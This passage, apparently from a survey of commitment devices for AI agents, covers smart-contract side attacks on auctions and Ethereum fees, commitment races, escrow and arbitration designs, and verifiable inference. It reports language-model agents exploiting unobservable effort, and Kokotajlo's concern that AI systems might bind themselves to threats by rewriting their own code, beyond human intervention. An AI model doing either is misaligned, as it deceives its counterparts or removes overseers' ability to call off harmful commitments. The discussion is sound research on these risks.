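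Committing first can be a disadvantage. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that must commit to one move and reveal it will lose, but a player that can commit to a response to each of the other's moves will always win. Harrenstein and colleagues find that whether it is better to commit earlier depends on the type of commitment. In Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's model, having the first contract never hurts, because its owner can choose a contract that leaves all of its moves open.

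### Reasoning about many contracts

The number of possible contracts grows exponentially with the number of decisions. An agent with ten decisions, each between two moves, can rule out one move, the other, or neither at each decision, which gives it 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible contracts. An agent that commits first may need to choose a response to every one of them.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found a faster method for two contracts when players always know which position they are in and don't choose moves at random. The method works backwards through the tree and lists the outcomes that the first player could bring about from each position. It adds an outcome to the list if the first player can threaten the second with something worse. For a tree with *m* positions and ℓ possible endings, the running time is at most proportional to *m* × ℓ.

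Other cases are much harder:

| Contracts | Players always know their position | Players may not know their position |
|---|---|---|
| One | Fast | NP-complete |
| Two | Fast | At least as hard as one, and probably harder |
| Three | Conjectured to be NP-complete | Probably harder again |
| No limit | PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-hard |

No known method is fast for every NP-complete problem, and computer scientists believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder still. The difficulty arises because contracts can respond to other contracts. The first player must work out whether it has a contract that, whatever the second player deploys, leaves the third with a contract that leads to a good result, and so on. Randomness adds to the difficulty. If players can use lotteries, finding the best commitment is NP-complete even with one contract and full knowledge of the position.

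An agent on a public blockchain, where anyone can deploy a contract, therefore cannot count on working out its best contract or checking that a deal is safe from other parties' contracts. But these results describe the hardest cases, and many real games have a simple structure. The difficulty also offers little protection against an attacker, who needs to find only one threat that works. Landis and Schwartzbach point out that a threatening contract doesn't have to analyze the other contracts, because it can require the other side to deploy one exact text and check for a match, much like the copy-matching programs described earlier.

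### Contracts that attack other contracts

Designers of auctions and other mechanisms usually assume that players have only the moves the rules mention. On a blockchain, players can also deploy a "side contract", which acts for them in a game somebody else designed. In *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, Landis and Schwartzbach compare these contracts to ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that ransomware becomes more effective if the attacker can credibly promise to restore the files.

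*Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes an attack on auctions of identical items. Suppose two items are for sale and three bidders value an item at 5, 8 and 12. The two highest bids win, and each winner pays its own bid. If the bidders know each other's values, the top two will each bid slightly more than 5. They gain about 3 and 7, and the seller earns about 10.

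Now suppose the bidder who values the item at 12 deploys a contract first. If both other bidders commit to bidding one cent, the contract will bid two cents. Otherwise it will bid slightly more than 5, as before. If the others comply, each has a 50% chance of getting the second item almost for free. This is worth 2.5 to the lowest bidder, who would otherwise get nothing, and 4 to the middle bidder, who would otherwise gain 3. Both therefore comply, and the seller earns three cents.

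The lowest bidder can also lead the attack, by threatening to bid slightly more than 8. Carrying out the threat would mean paying over 8 for something it values at 5, so only the contract makes the threat credible. The highest bidder would then have to pay more than 8 and would gain less than 4, so it prefers an even chance of getting the item for free, which is worth 6 to it. In an ordinary auction, it would have gained 7.

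| Gains | Bidder with value 5 | Bidder with value 8 | Bidder with value 12 | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Highest bidder commits first | 2.5 | 4 | 12 | almost 0 |
| Lowest bidder commits first | 5 | 4 | 6 | almost 0 |

The first attack resembles a cartel that benefits every bidder. The second also involves extortion, since one bidder ends up worse off than if nobody could commit.

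Both attacks depend on the bidders having fairly similar values. If the lowest bidder valued the item at 3 instead of 5, the middle bidder would gain 5 in the ordinary auction, so would refuse to join a lottery worth 4. In larger auctions, the leader can persuade the bidders with the highest values to join by promising them a free item instead of a place in the lottery. Landis and Schwartzbach proved that if there are many bidders and their values are spread evenly over a range, the attack almost always works as long as bidders outnumber items by less than 53%.

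The attack also works on the Ethereum blockchain's system for allocating space in its blocks. Users pay a base fee, which the network destroys, and can add a tip for whoever assembles the block. The attack removes nearly all the tips. It assumes that users can estimate how much block space is worth to each other, which is plausible because pending transactions are public, and that they don't mind risk. Users who dislike risk would be less willing to enter the lottery. Landis and Schwartzbach add that analysing such attacks may help predict how advanced AI systems with internet access will behave.

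Sellers can use the same technique against buyers. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) studies traders on a blockchain exchange, who have to wait for someone to include their transaction in a block. The people who assemble blocks can already profit by placing their own trades around a trader's transaction, which worsens the trader's price. In the model, the trader is a customer walking past a row of popsicle vendors, who represent the assemblers of successive blocks. A popsicle is worth 1 to the customer at the first vendor, and its value falls by, say, 10% with each further step.

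Competition normally limits the first vendor to a price of 0.1, because at any higher price the customer would do better to walk on and get a free popsicle from the second vendor. But suppose the first vendor deploys a contract that gives popsicles away if any other vendor charges less than 1. A vendor that undercuts then sells nothing, so it loses nothing by agreeing to charge 1. Once every other vendor has committed to that price, the first vendor can charge the customer the popsicle's full value of 1, because no other vendor is cheaper.

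The other vendors and the customer are indifferent between complying and refusing, but the first vendor could use small payments to get them to comply. Landis and Schwartzbach thought that nobody could carry out this attack in 2024, partly because contracts on most blockchains could use only a limited set of instructions. They worried that more capable blockchains would make it possible.

### Games that contracts do not change

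A game is "Stackelberg resilient" if letting the players commit through contracts, in any order, leaves the equilibrium payoffs unchanged. For example, a game is resilient if its equilibrium is already every player's favourite outcome, because nobody can gain from a threat. In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach show that resilience is easy to check in two-player games where the players always know their position, but hard to check in general.

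Two designs for the same task can differ in this respect. Consider a contract for selling a digital item worth 10 to the buyer. The price is 5, and each side pays a deposit of 3. The seller submits an item, and the buyer accepts or disputes it. In a dispute, the contract automatically checks the item, and whoever was at fault loses their deposit. The buyer gains 5 from an honest sale.

The seller can deploy a side contract that submits a wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing whatever arrives. A buyer who complies receives the right item but loses the deposit for a false complaint, and so gains 10 − 5 − 3 = 2. Refusing would bring a wrong item and a refund, for a gain of 0, so the buyer complies.

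The seller receives 5 with or without the attack, so it would attack only if it were at least slightly malicious. The attack also requires that the buyer can deploy a contract. A buyer that couldn't would accept a correct item when it arrived, and the seller could not demand a commitment from it. The ability to commit can therefore expose an agent to attack. With these numbers, a deposit above 5 would prevent the attack. In the original version of the design, which also lets players submit meaningless data, the attack works whatever the deposit.

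In the other design, the seller delivers the item outside the blockchain, and a data feed settles any dispute that the seller contests. The feed is sometimes wrong, so a seller who provoked a false complaint would risk losing the payment. This design is resilient as long as the feed is right more often than not and the deposits are suitable.

Landis and Schwartzbach also proved that if a game is resilient when a given number of players can commit, it remains so when fewer can. Adding a contract at the end of the order therefore cannot undo a successful attack, but adding one at the beginning sometimes can. Suppose player 1 chooses whether player 2 or player 3 will make a final decision:

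| Outcome | Who can choose it | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | Player 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| X | Player 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Y | Player 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Z | Player 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Without contracts, player 1 lets player 2 decide, and player 2 picks Y. But player 1 prefers Z. It can deploy a contract that gives player 3 the decision unless player 2 commits to Z. Player 3 would pick X, which is even worse for player 2 than Z, so player 2 commits to Z.

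Player 3 gets only 1 from this, and can prevent it by committing, before player 1 does, to pick W if player 1 makes the threat. Player 2 would then refuse to give in, and player 1 would get 2 instead of 3, so it has no reason to make the threat. This defence fails if player 3 can commit only after the others, because player 3's best choice by then is X, and player 2 knows it.

### The race to commit first

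If the order of commitments can decide who gets nearly everything, agents have a reason to commit before thinking carefully. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this could be dangerous for advanced AI systems. Agents would collectively benefit from learning more about the world and each other before committing, but each gains by committing earlier.

Results are worst when agents commit without knowing about each other's commitments. If two agents each lock in a demand for 9 of 10 units, both get nothing. A blockchain puts contracts in order, but both agents might send theirs before either sees the other's. Whoever assembles the block also chooses the order within it, so the advantage of committing first may go to that party or to whoever pays it most.

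This can happen even when neither agent is greedy. Suppose A's agent commits to rejecting any split that gives it less than 5, because it considers an equal split fair. B's agent commits to rejecting anything below 6, because company B contributed more. Each may see its commitment as protection against bullies, yet they cannot reach a deal. Kokotajlo describes a more extreme case, in which two AI systems commit to punishing bullies, define bullying slightly differently and end up at war.

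One objection to worrying about commitment races is that serious threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could bind itself much more easily than a person can, by changing its own code, and might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. Another objection is that any agent foolish enough to rush into such commitments would make too many other mistakes to be dangerous. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not rely on it. He is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

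The argument is strongest for agents that meet once, when the stakes are high and nobody enforces rules against extortion. It seems weaker for routine trade, where a company can usually find another partner. Even in routine trade, binding commitments can be harmful if they rest on a mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives a military example of such a mistake, in which a false alarm triggers a threat that nobody can call off. It also notes that such commitments may be credible only if humans cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to hand over control.

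### Ways to slow or soften the race

Agents can make their commitments depend on other agents' commitments. In the division, a contract could accept 5 units from any agent whose contract also accepts 5, and concede if someone has already locked in a higher demand. Conceding avoids a clash but rewards the agent that committed first. A contract that refuses to concede gives others less reason to make high demands, but risks leaving both sides with nothing. The folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues shows that conditional commitments can sustain either a fair split or a 9–1 split, so agents still need a way to choose between them.

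Simultaneous submission removes the advantage of moving first. Each agent could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its contract and reveal the contract only after the other has published its fingerprint too. Neither could then tailor its demand to the other's contract, but two demands for 9 could still be incompatible. An agent might also commit before submission in some other way, for example by handing the negotiation to a program that always demands 9.

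A blockchain could instead make all contracts provisional for a fixed period, so that agents whose demands clash have time to withdraw them. Final decisions would have to stay secret until the period ended, to prevent a second race in which each agent tries to be the first to prove it won't withdraw. Agents could still get around the rules by committing on another platform.

Agents can also make unfair demands unprofitable by sometimes rejecting them. Suppose B's agent thinks an equal split of 10 units is fair, but A demands 9. If B's agent accepts with a probability of 55%, A can expect 0.55 × 9 = 4.95 units, slightly less than the 5 it would get by asking for an equal split. B would still get its 1 unit 55% of the time, which is better for B than always refusing.

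In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk), DiGiovanni (2026) argues that a policy like this deters only agents who expect it, in reply to the suggestion that it solves the problem for smart agents. If A's agent locked in its demand because it thought B's agent would always give in, the policy comes too late to deter it, and both get nothing 45% of the time.

DiGiovanni's agenda is instead about how to limit the damage when bargaining fails. A "safe Pareto improvement" is a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair. One example is a surrogate goal. Suppose company B's agent might threaten to delete company A's data. A could have its own agent respond to threats against a worthless token exactly as it would to threats against the data. If a threat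 against the token is easier to carry out, B's agent will threaten the token instead. B's agent has the same bargaining power as before, but if negotiations fail, A loses only the token.

Another example is renegotiation, in which agents bargain as usual but agree in advance to switch to a less destructive outcome if their demands clash. In the division, they could agree that after a clash each gets what the other's demand would have left it, so two agents that both demand 9 would get 1 each instead of nothing. Such agreements may be hard to find. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can verify afterwards and finds that checking whether a safe Pareto improvement exists is easy in some settings and NP-hard in others.

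Softening the consequences may also lead agents to demand more. Under the agreement just described, an agent facing a demand for 9 gets 1 whether it concedes or demands 9 itself. Against an agent that demands only 1, it gets 9 by demanding 9, so demanding 9 is never worse than conceding and is sometimes much better. If both agents demand 9, each gets 1 instead of the 5 they would get from an equal split. DiGiovanni acknowledges the problem and expects agents to join such agreements only if joining gives the other side no reason to raise its demands. How to define and check this condition is still open.

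## Escrow, deposits and contracts for payment

A commitment device can work without ruling out any moves. Under escrow, agents can still defect, but they lose their deposits if they do.

### How large a deposit must be

Suppose each company in the slot trade puts a deposit of *d* into escrow before noon. Its agent gets the deposit back if it transfers its slot and loses the deposit otherwise. If only one company pays in, it gets its money back and the agents play the original game.

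| Payoffs (A, B) | B transfers | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A transfers | 2, 2 | 0, 3 − *d* |
| A keeps | 3 − *d*, 0 | 1 − *d*, 1 − *d* |

Without deposits, each agent did better by 1 if it kept its slot, whatever the other agent did. A deposit of 1 cancels that advantage, and anything above 1 makes transferring strictly dominant. With a deposit of 1.5, A's agent gets 2 by transferring and 1.5 by keeping if B's agent transfers, and 0 by transferring and −0.5 by keeping if B's agent keeps. Both agents then transfer and get their deposits back, so the only cost is having the money tied up for a while.

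This assumes that the escrow holder always knows who defected. Suppose instead that a defector loses its deposit with probability *p*, and a cooperator wrongly loses it with probability *f*. Defecting then costs *pd* on average and cooperating costs *fd*. Since defecting still gains 1, cooperation is at least as good only if (*p* − *f*)*d* is 1 or more, which means that

*d* ≥ 1/(*p* − *f*).

If a cooperator is as likely to lose its deposit as a defector, no deposit is large enough. The table shows the smallest sufficient deposit for several error rates, and what each company can then expect if both cooperate.

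| Defector penalised (*p*) | Cooperator penalised (*f*) | Smallest deposit | Average payoff from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 0% | 1.11 | 2 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.25 | 1.88 |
| 60% | 20% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 30% | 3.33 | 1 |
| 60% | 50% | 10 | −3 |

In the last row, the deposit makes cooperation the better move, but no sensible company would pay it, because the company can get 1 without a deposit. The scheme is worth joining only if a defector is more than twice as likely as a cooperator to lose its deposit.

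The escrow holder could give forfeited deposits to the other company instead of destroying them. Each company's gains from wrongful penalties would then offset its losses on average, and the smallest sufficient deposit would stay the same. But each company would profit from accusing the other falsely, which would probably make wrongful penalties more common. Anything that makes penalties less reliable, such as a false data feed or a person's power to cancel a forfeit, requires a larger deposit, which the agent's principal may eventually be unable to afford.

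### Selling a file with two deposits

In the slot trade, a program can check who transferred a token. In most sales, though, one side pays and the other delivers something outside the blockchain, so whoever goes first has to trust the other. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) presents an escrow contract for selling a digital file without a third party. The previous section described how a seller could exploit this design with a side contract. The escrow contract relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file and that in practice no other file shares.

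1. The seller publishes a contract containing the price and the file's hash, and pays a deposit into it.
2. The buyer, who already knows the hash of the file it wants, pays in the price and a deposit of its own.
3. The seller signs the file cryptographically, encrypts it and sends it to the buyer directly.
4. The buyer decrypts the file and computes its hash. It then either accepts the delivery or complains, and backs up a complaint by forwarding the signed file to the contract.
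5. If the buyer accepts, the contract pays the seller and returns both deposits. If the buyer complains, the contract computes the hash itself. If the hash is wrong, the buyer gets everything back and the seller loses its deposit. If the hash is right, the seller gets the price and the buyer loses its deposit.

The contract cannot settle a complaint if the buyer forwards data without the seller's valid signature, because either side could be to blame. It then destroys both deposits and the payment. If the buyer never responds, all the money stays locked.

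Suppose the file is worth 10 to the buyer, the price is 5, each deposit is 3, and copying the file costs the seller nothing:

| Seller sends | Buyer's response | Buyer gains | Seller gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right file | Accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Right file | Complains and forwards it | 2 | 5 |
| Right file | Forwards garbage or doesn't respond | 2 | −3 |
| Wrong file | Complains and forwards it | 0 | −3 |
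| Garbage | Complains and forwards it | −8 | −3 |

A buyer that received the right file does best by accepting it, and a seller that expects this does best by sending the right file. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari conclude that honesty on both sides is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, however small the deposits are.

The last row has a problem, though, because a buyer that receives garbage loses 8 by complaining but only the price of 5 if it accepts the delivery and gets its deposit back. The seller then earns 5 for sending nothing useful. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari do not analyse this response, and a larger buyer deposit makes accepting more attractive. In the simplified version that Landis and Schwartzbach analyse, the seller submits the file or an encrypted copy to the contract itself, which would leave no doubt about who sent the garbage.

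The design also requires the buyer to know the right hash before it pays. That is realistic for a published dataset or software. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari suggest that it could even work for physical goods in a box with a digital lock, if someone checks the contents before the key is hashed. But if company A hires B's agent to write a market report, there is no hash to compare because the report doesn't exist yet. A hash also doesn't establish whether a file is any good.

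### When someone has to judge the delivery

In *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, Schwartzbach (2020) proposed an escrow contract for goods and services that a program cannot check, such as a book or a roof repair. It needs an arbiter only if there is a dispute.

1. The buyer pays the price into the contract.
2. The seller delivers outside the blockchain.
3. The buyer either accepts, in which case the contract pays the seller, or disputes the delivery and adds a wager.
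4. The seller either gives in, in which case the buyer gets back the price and the wager, or adds an equal wager.
5. If both have wagered, they submit evidence to the arbiter. The winner receives the price and its own wager. The loser's wager pays the arbiter.

Suppose again that the goods are worth 10 to the buyer and cost 5. The wager is 5, and the arbiter picks the wrong side 20% of the time. A seller that delivered and faces a false complaint gains 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 on average by fighting it and nothing by giving in, so it fights. A seller that did not deliver would win only 20% of the time and lose 3 on average by fighting, so it gives in and the buyer gets a refund.

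A buyer that receives the goods and complains anyway keeps them but has an 80% chance of losing both the price and the wager. Its average gain is 10 − 0.8 × 10 = 2, compared with 5 from accepting. So the buyer is honest as well, and the seller delivers as long as the goods are worth less than 5 to it.

If the wager is too small, a dishonest seller may gamble on the arbiter making a mistake. If it is too large, an honest seller may not dare to respond to a false complaint. For a price of 5, the wager has to lie between these limits:

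| Arbiter's error rate | Wager must be above | Wager must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 45 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 20 |
| 40% | 3.33 | 7.5 |
| 50% | No wager works | No wager works |

A wager equal to the price works whenever the arbiter is right more than half the time. If the error rate is γ, an honest seller gains, on average, the price times (1 − 2γ) by fighting a dispute, and a dishonest one loses the same amount. This is another form of the deposit formula, since a dishonest party loses its wager with probability 1 − γ and an honest one with probability γ, a difference of 1 − 2γ. Schwartzbach showed that changing how much winners and losers receive cannot compensate for an arbiter that is wrong half the time or more.

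Deciding disputes by coin toss is the borderline case. If the wager equals the price, honesty is still an equilibrium, but nobody loses by being dishonest. Juries could be more accurate than a coin toss if jurors studied the evidence, but they need a reason to do so. Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, rewards jurors who vote with the majority, on the theory that each will expect the others to vote for the truth. When Schwartzbach wrote, nobody had studied how often its juries were wrong.

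The contract also has to specify what happens if the buyer doesn't respond in time. In that case, it treats the goods as delivered and pays the seller. An AI agent that crashes after depositing its payment could therefore pay for work it never received.

### Promises to pay each other

Companies can also change each other's incentives without an escrow holder's deposit rules, by promising payments that depend on what the other does. In the slot trade, suppose each company makes a binding promise to pay the other 1.1 for transferring its slot. Transferring is then the dominant strategy for both. If B transfers, A gets 2 by transferring, since the payments cancel, and 3 − 1.1 = 1.9 by keeping its slot. If B keeps its slot, A gets 1.1 by transferring and 1 by keeping.

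But self-interested companies might not make these promises. Jackson and Wilkie (2002), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, studied games in which all players announce binding promises at the same time and then choose their moves. In one example, two people can each pay 5 to provide one unit of something that both will use. The first unit is worth 4 to each person and the second is worth 3.

| Payoffs (first, second) | Second contributes | Second doesn't |
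|---|---|---|
| First contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| First doesn't | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each player promises the other 2 for contributing, both are willing to contribute and both get 2. But the first player can do better by promising the second slightly more than 1 for every unit contributed, including its own. The first player then won't contribute, because doing so would cost it more than the second player's promise covers. The second player still will, because the payment turns a loss of 1 into a small gain. The first player ends up with almost 3 and the second with almost nothing.

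Since both people can try this, the efficient promises are not an equilibrium. Jackson and Wilkie show that every equilibrium of this example is inefficient, even though both people know all the payoffs and can make any promise at no cost. Each person uses promises to steer the other toward the outcome that is best for themselves, which doesn't maximise the total payoff.

The slot trade is a borderline case under their conditions. A can get just under 2 by offering B just over 1 and keeping its own slot. This is no better than mutual cooperation, so cooperation can survive. If a lone defector got 3.2 instead of 3, the same offer would get A almost 2.2, and the companies could no longer both cooperate in any equilibrium where they choose their promises and moves without randomising.

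A promise of payment can also work as a threat. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example with two drivers heading towards each other. If only the first driver swerves, it gets 1 and the second gets 2. If only the second swerves, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. If neither swerves, each loses 10. The first driver can promise to pay the second 20 if the first swerves and the second doesn't. Swerving is now so costly for the first driver that it will certainly go straight, so the second has to swerve. The first driver therefore never has to pay, and the drivers' total payoff falls from 3 to 2.

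### Contracts that everyone has to accept

A veto offers some protection against such promises. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied contracts that one agent proposes and that take effect only if all agents accept. In their example, a defector pays the other agent 1.5. Their payoffs are those of the slot trade with 3 subtracted from each, so the same contract works there:

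| Payoffs (A, B) | B transfers | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A transfers | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| A keeps | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Transferring is each company's dominant strategy under this contract. Each gets 2 if both accept the contract and 1 if either refuses, so both have reason to accept.

Christoffersen and colleagues state a much more general result for interactions with many steps. If contracts can depend on everything that happens and payments can be large enough, every subgame perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total payoff. This result seems to require that agents accept any contract they would benefit from. Otherwise, universal defection can persist, as with the payment contracts that Tewolde and colleagues compared with mediators.

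In the theorem's equilibrium, the agent that proposes the contract gets the entire gain. In the slot trade, A's agent could charge B a signing fee of just under 1. B would then get slightly more than the 1 it would have without a contract, and A would get almost 3. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that this split may not matter for a fleet of robots with one owner, but is clearly unfair in other settings.

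Geffner and colleagues describe a procedure that allows other divisions. The players make promises over many rounds, and each can promise only a small amount per round. After each round, they must all agree to continue. If anyone breaks the plan, the others stop and return to an equilibrium of the original game.

In one example, the players start from an equilibrium that pays both of them 0, and they could move to an outcome that pays the first player 10 and the second −3. If the first player could make a single offer that the second cannot refuse, a payment of 1 would be enough to make this outcome an equilibrium, and the second player could end up with −2, worse than the original 0. Under the gradual procedure, the first player promises 1 per round for six rounds, and they end up with 4 and 3. If the first player stops paying early, the second goes back to the original equilibrium. The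 cap matters because a single large promise could destroy that equilibrium, and the second player could then no longer threaten to go back to it.

Geffner and colleagues proved that this procedure can achieve any division of the highest possible total that leaves everyone strictly better off than in the original equilibrium, provided that small promises cannot destroy that equilibrium. In the slot trade, the possible divisions include 2 each and a split of 2.9 and 1.1. Because the procedure doesn't settle who gets what, Geffner and colleagues suggest fixing a default in advance, such as an equal split of the gains, for players who can't agree.

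Even if the players can't pay each other and can only promise to destroy some of their own money, as with a forfeited deposit, they can still reach any single outcome that is strictly better for all of them than the original equilibrium, but they can't redistribute the gains.

### What a contract cannot tell apart

All of these contracts need to distinguish between good and bad behaviour. Suppose that after swapping slots, each company can secretly slow down the slot it gave away by flooding the data centre with other jobs, which raises its own payoff by 0.5 and reduces the other company's by 1. The contract can only check that both tokens changed hands, so it returns both deposits, however large, whether or not anyone did this. Each company will slow down the other's slot, and both end up with 1.5 instead of 2.

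*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this using the economic theory of incomplete contracts. In its model, the world can be in many states, and a contract must apply the same rule in any states it cannot distinguish, even if the best action differs between them. The paper's theorem states that if agents care only about their own payoffs, some expected loss remains under every available contract or other mechanism. This loss is at least the probability of the rarest state multiplied by the smallest loss from a suboptimal outcome.

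The theorem rests on a strong assumption. Confusing two states isn't enough, because agents may know which state they are in and choose the best actions anyway. Huang and colleagues assume that under every available mechanism there are some states, with a positive probability, in which *no* outcome with the highest total payoff is an equilibrium. Once we accept that, the loss follows almost immediately. The more informative question is when the assumption holds, and they give two sufficient conditions for situations where defection is always the dominant move:

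- **Defection leaves no evidence.** If the record looks the same whether or not an agent defected, any payment based on the record is the same too, so it cannot deter defection. The secret slowdown is an example.
- **Penalties are too small.** The contract can detect defection, but the largest possible penalty is smaller than the gain. In the slot trade with perfect detection, this happens if the companies cannot afford deposits of at least 1.

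The assumption fails if a contract can verify the relevant outcomes and payments have no limit. Huang and colleagues also discuss an objection by the economists Maskin and Tirole, who argued that a contract may not need to describe every future event. If the parties can predict the possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate, they may be able to write a contract about the payoffs instead. Other economists have questioned whether real parties can do this.

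### Agents that also value the other side's gains

If a contract can't remove the temptation to defect, agents might still cooperate if they care about each other's payoffs. Huang and colleagues model an agent that maximises its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff of all agents. In the slot trade, an agent that transfers lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the total by 1, so it prefers to transfer if λ is above 1. The same threshold applies to the secret slowdown, which raises a company's payoff by 0.5 and lowers the total by 0.5.

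The experiments tested this idea with five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B. In one, pairs of agents played Prisoner's Dilemmas in which they also chose how much effort to put in. Contracts could depend on whether an agent cooperated, but not on its effort. The agents negotiated the contracts, and in some runs a program enforced them. The table shows how often play ended in the outcome with the highest total payoff, averaged over the models.

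| Contract | Agents told to maximise their own payoff | Agents without such instructions | Agents told to maximise the group's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Not enforced | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100% |
| Enforced | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |

Under enforced contracts, selfish agents cooperated in 82% of cases but often made little effort. Without the hidden effort choice, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents shrank to 16 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. This fits the theory that the agents exploited the fact that effort could not be observed under the contract.

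The results in the last column are near-perfect because the models were doing what the prompt asked. In the middle column, agents without special instructions rarely reached the best outcome on their own, but did so almost 90% of the time once they had discussed a contract, whether or not anyone enforced it. For these agents, discussing a contract seems to have mattered more than the penalties in it.

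In another experiment, groups of agents fished from a shared pond where the fish could run out. Replacing selfish agents with prosocial ones made the fish stock last about four months longer on average. Enforced contracts reduced the total catch when the fish reproduced at a known rate, because the models set the limits too low. When a contract was provably inefficient, the models renegotiated it in only 12.2% of rounds. A contract can therefore fall short because it is badly written, even if it could in principle have covered everything that mattered.

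Huang and colleagues also estimated λ from how the models played simple games without contracts or special instructions. It was about 4 or more for GPT-4o but between 0 and 0.11 for the other four models, far below the threshold of 1 in the slot trade. Developers or principals would have to deliberately make such agents prosocial. Two companies both benefit if both their agents are prosocial, but each would gain more if only the *other* company's agent were. Companies therefore face the original dilemma again when they choose their agents, unless each can verify the other's choice.

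### Who decides whether an AI agent delivered

By late 2026, companies were building payment systems for AI agents, but it was still largely unsettled who would judge the agents' work. One of the main protocols, x402, uses the long-unused web status code 402 ("Payment Required") to let a server require payment from an agent before providing a service. *Payouts.com And Casper Build On-Chain Rails For AI Agent Payments* (Faridi, 2026) describes a deployment that combines x402 with a blockchain so that agents can pay without borrowing a person's credentials. A payment request specifies what an agent owes, but doesn't determine whether the agent should get a refund if the service is poor.

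A clear record of what the parties agreed would help settle such disputes. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes an open standard that records the terms an agent accepted before a purchase and halts riskier choices until a person approves them. This record could show an arbiter what the seller promised, but not whether the seller delivered it.

Two proposals would pair escrow with a review of disputed work. Jeremy Allaire, CEO of the stablecoin company Circle, outlined a system for its Arc blockchain in which AI jurors or arbitrators, together with human arbitrators, would review disputed work by AI agents and decide whether to release the payment. According to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026), Allaire did not describe it as already running. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Service Plan Would Pair Escrow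 Payments With Human Review* (2026) covers a proposal for a service market in which a smart contract would hold the payment and human reviewers would settle disputes about quality. It would begin with a limited trial on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network.

The choice between human and AI arbiters depends partly on the price of the service. In Schwartzbach's contract, the loser of a dispute pays the arbiter with their wager. If an agent buys a service for five cents and the arbiter is wrong 20% of the time, the wager has to stay below 20 cents, because an honest seller would otherwise give in to false complaints. No person will study the evidence for that little. AI arbiters might, but the contract would still work only if they were right more than half the time and each step on the blockchain cost at most a few cents.

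## Making sure the device runs as promised

A deal can fail because an arbiter misjudges what an agent delivered, or because the commitment device itself doesn't do what the parties expected. An agent may not follow its published strategy, and a mediator may ignore its own rule. A smart contract depends on its code, on the people who run the ledger and on the cryptography they use.

### Hardware that identifies a program

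Attestation is cryptographic or hardware evidence that a particular program is the one running. The hardware version uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor that other software on the machine cannot read or change. If company A's agent runs in a TEE, company B can check it as follows:

1. A publishes the agent's code and instructions, and B computes their hash.
2. When the agent starts, A's processor computes the hash of what it has actually loaded.
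3. The processor signs this hash with a secret key that belongs to the chip.
4. B checks the signature with the manufacturer's public records and compares the two hashes.

If they match, B knows the agent has the published instructions. Attestation also makes tests more useful, because B can confirm that it now faces the same agent it tested earlier.

B no longer has to trust A, but it has to trust the manufacturer and the chip. The slowdown is small, generally less than 10% in tests of large language models on Nvidia's H100 chips. Physical attacks are a bigger problem. In October 2025, TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems, including some attestation keys. An attestation from a server in A's own building is therefore weaker evidence than one from a data centre that A cannot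 enter.

### Proofs that a model produced an answer

Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in hardware. The company running a model first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short string that fixes the weights without listing them. It can then prove that this model produced a particular answer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) writes the claim as *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*), where *W* is the weights, *x* the prompt, *r* the random seed and *y* the answer. If the proof is "zero-knowledge", it reveals nothing except that the claim is true, so the weights can stay secret.

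The person checking doesn't have to repeat the computation. The prover encodes the whole computation in polynomials, so that even one wrong step makes them differ from the correct ones. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so a check at a random point will almost certainly expose the error. Sable draws these points from a set of about 2¹²⁴ numbers, and Solberg calculates that a false proof has a chance of about 1 in 10³¹ of passing.

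Such proofs used to be practical only for small models. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) reported that the proofs could handle models the size of GPT-2, which has at most 1.5 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model that uses about 17 billion parameters per token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests uses ranging from consumer products to checking whether developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

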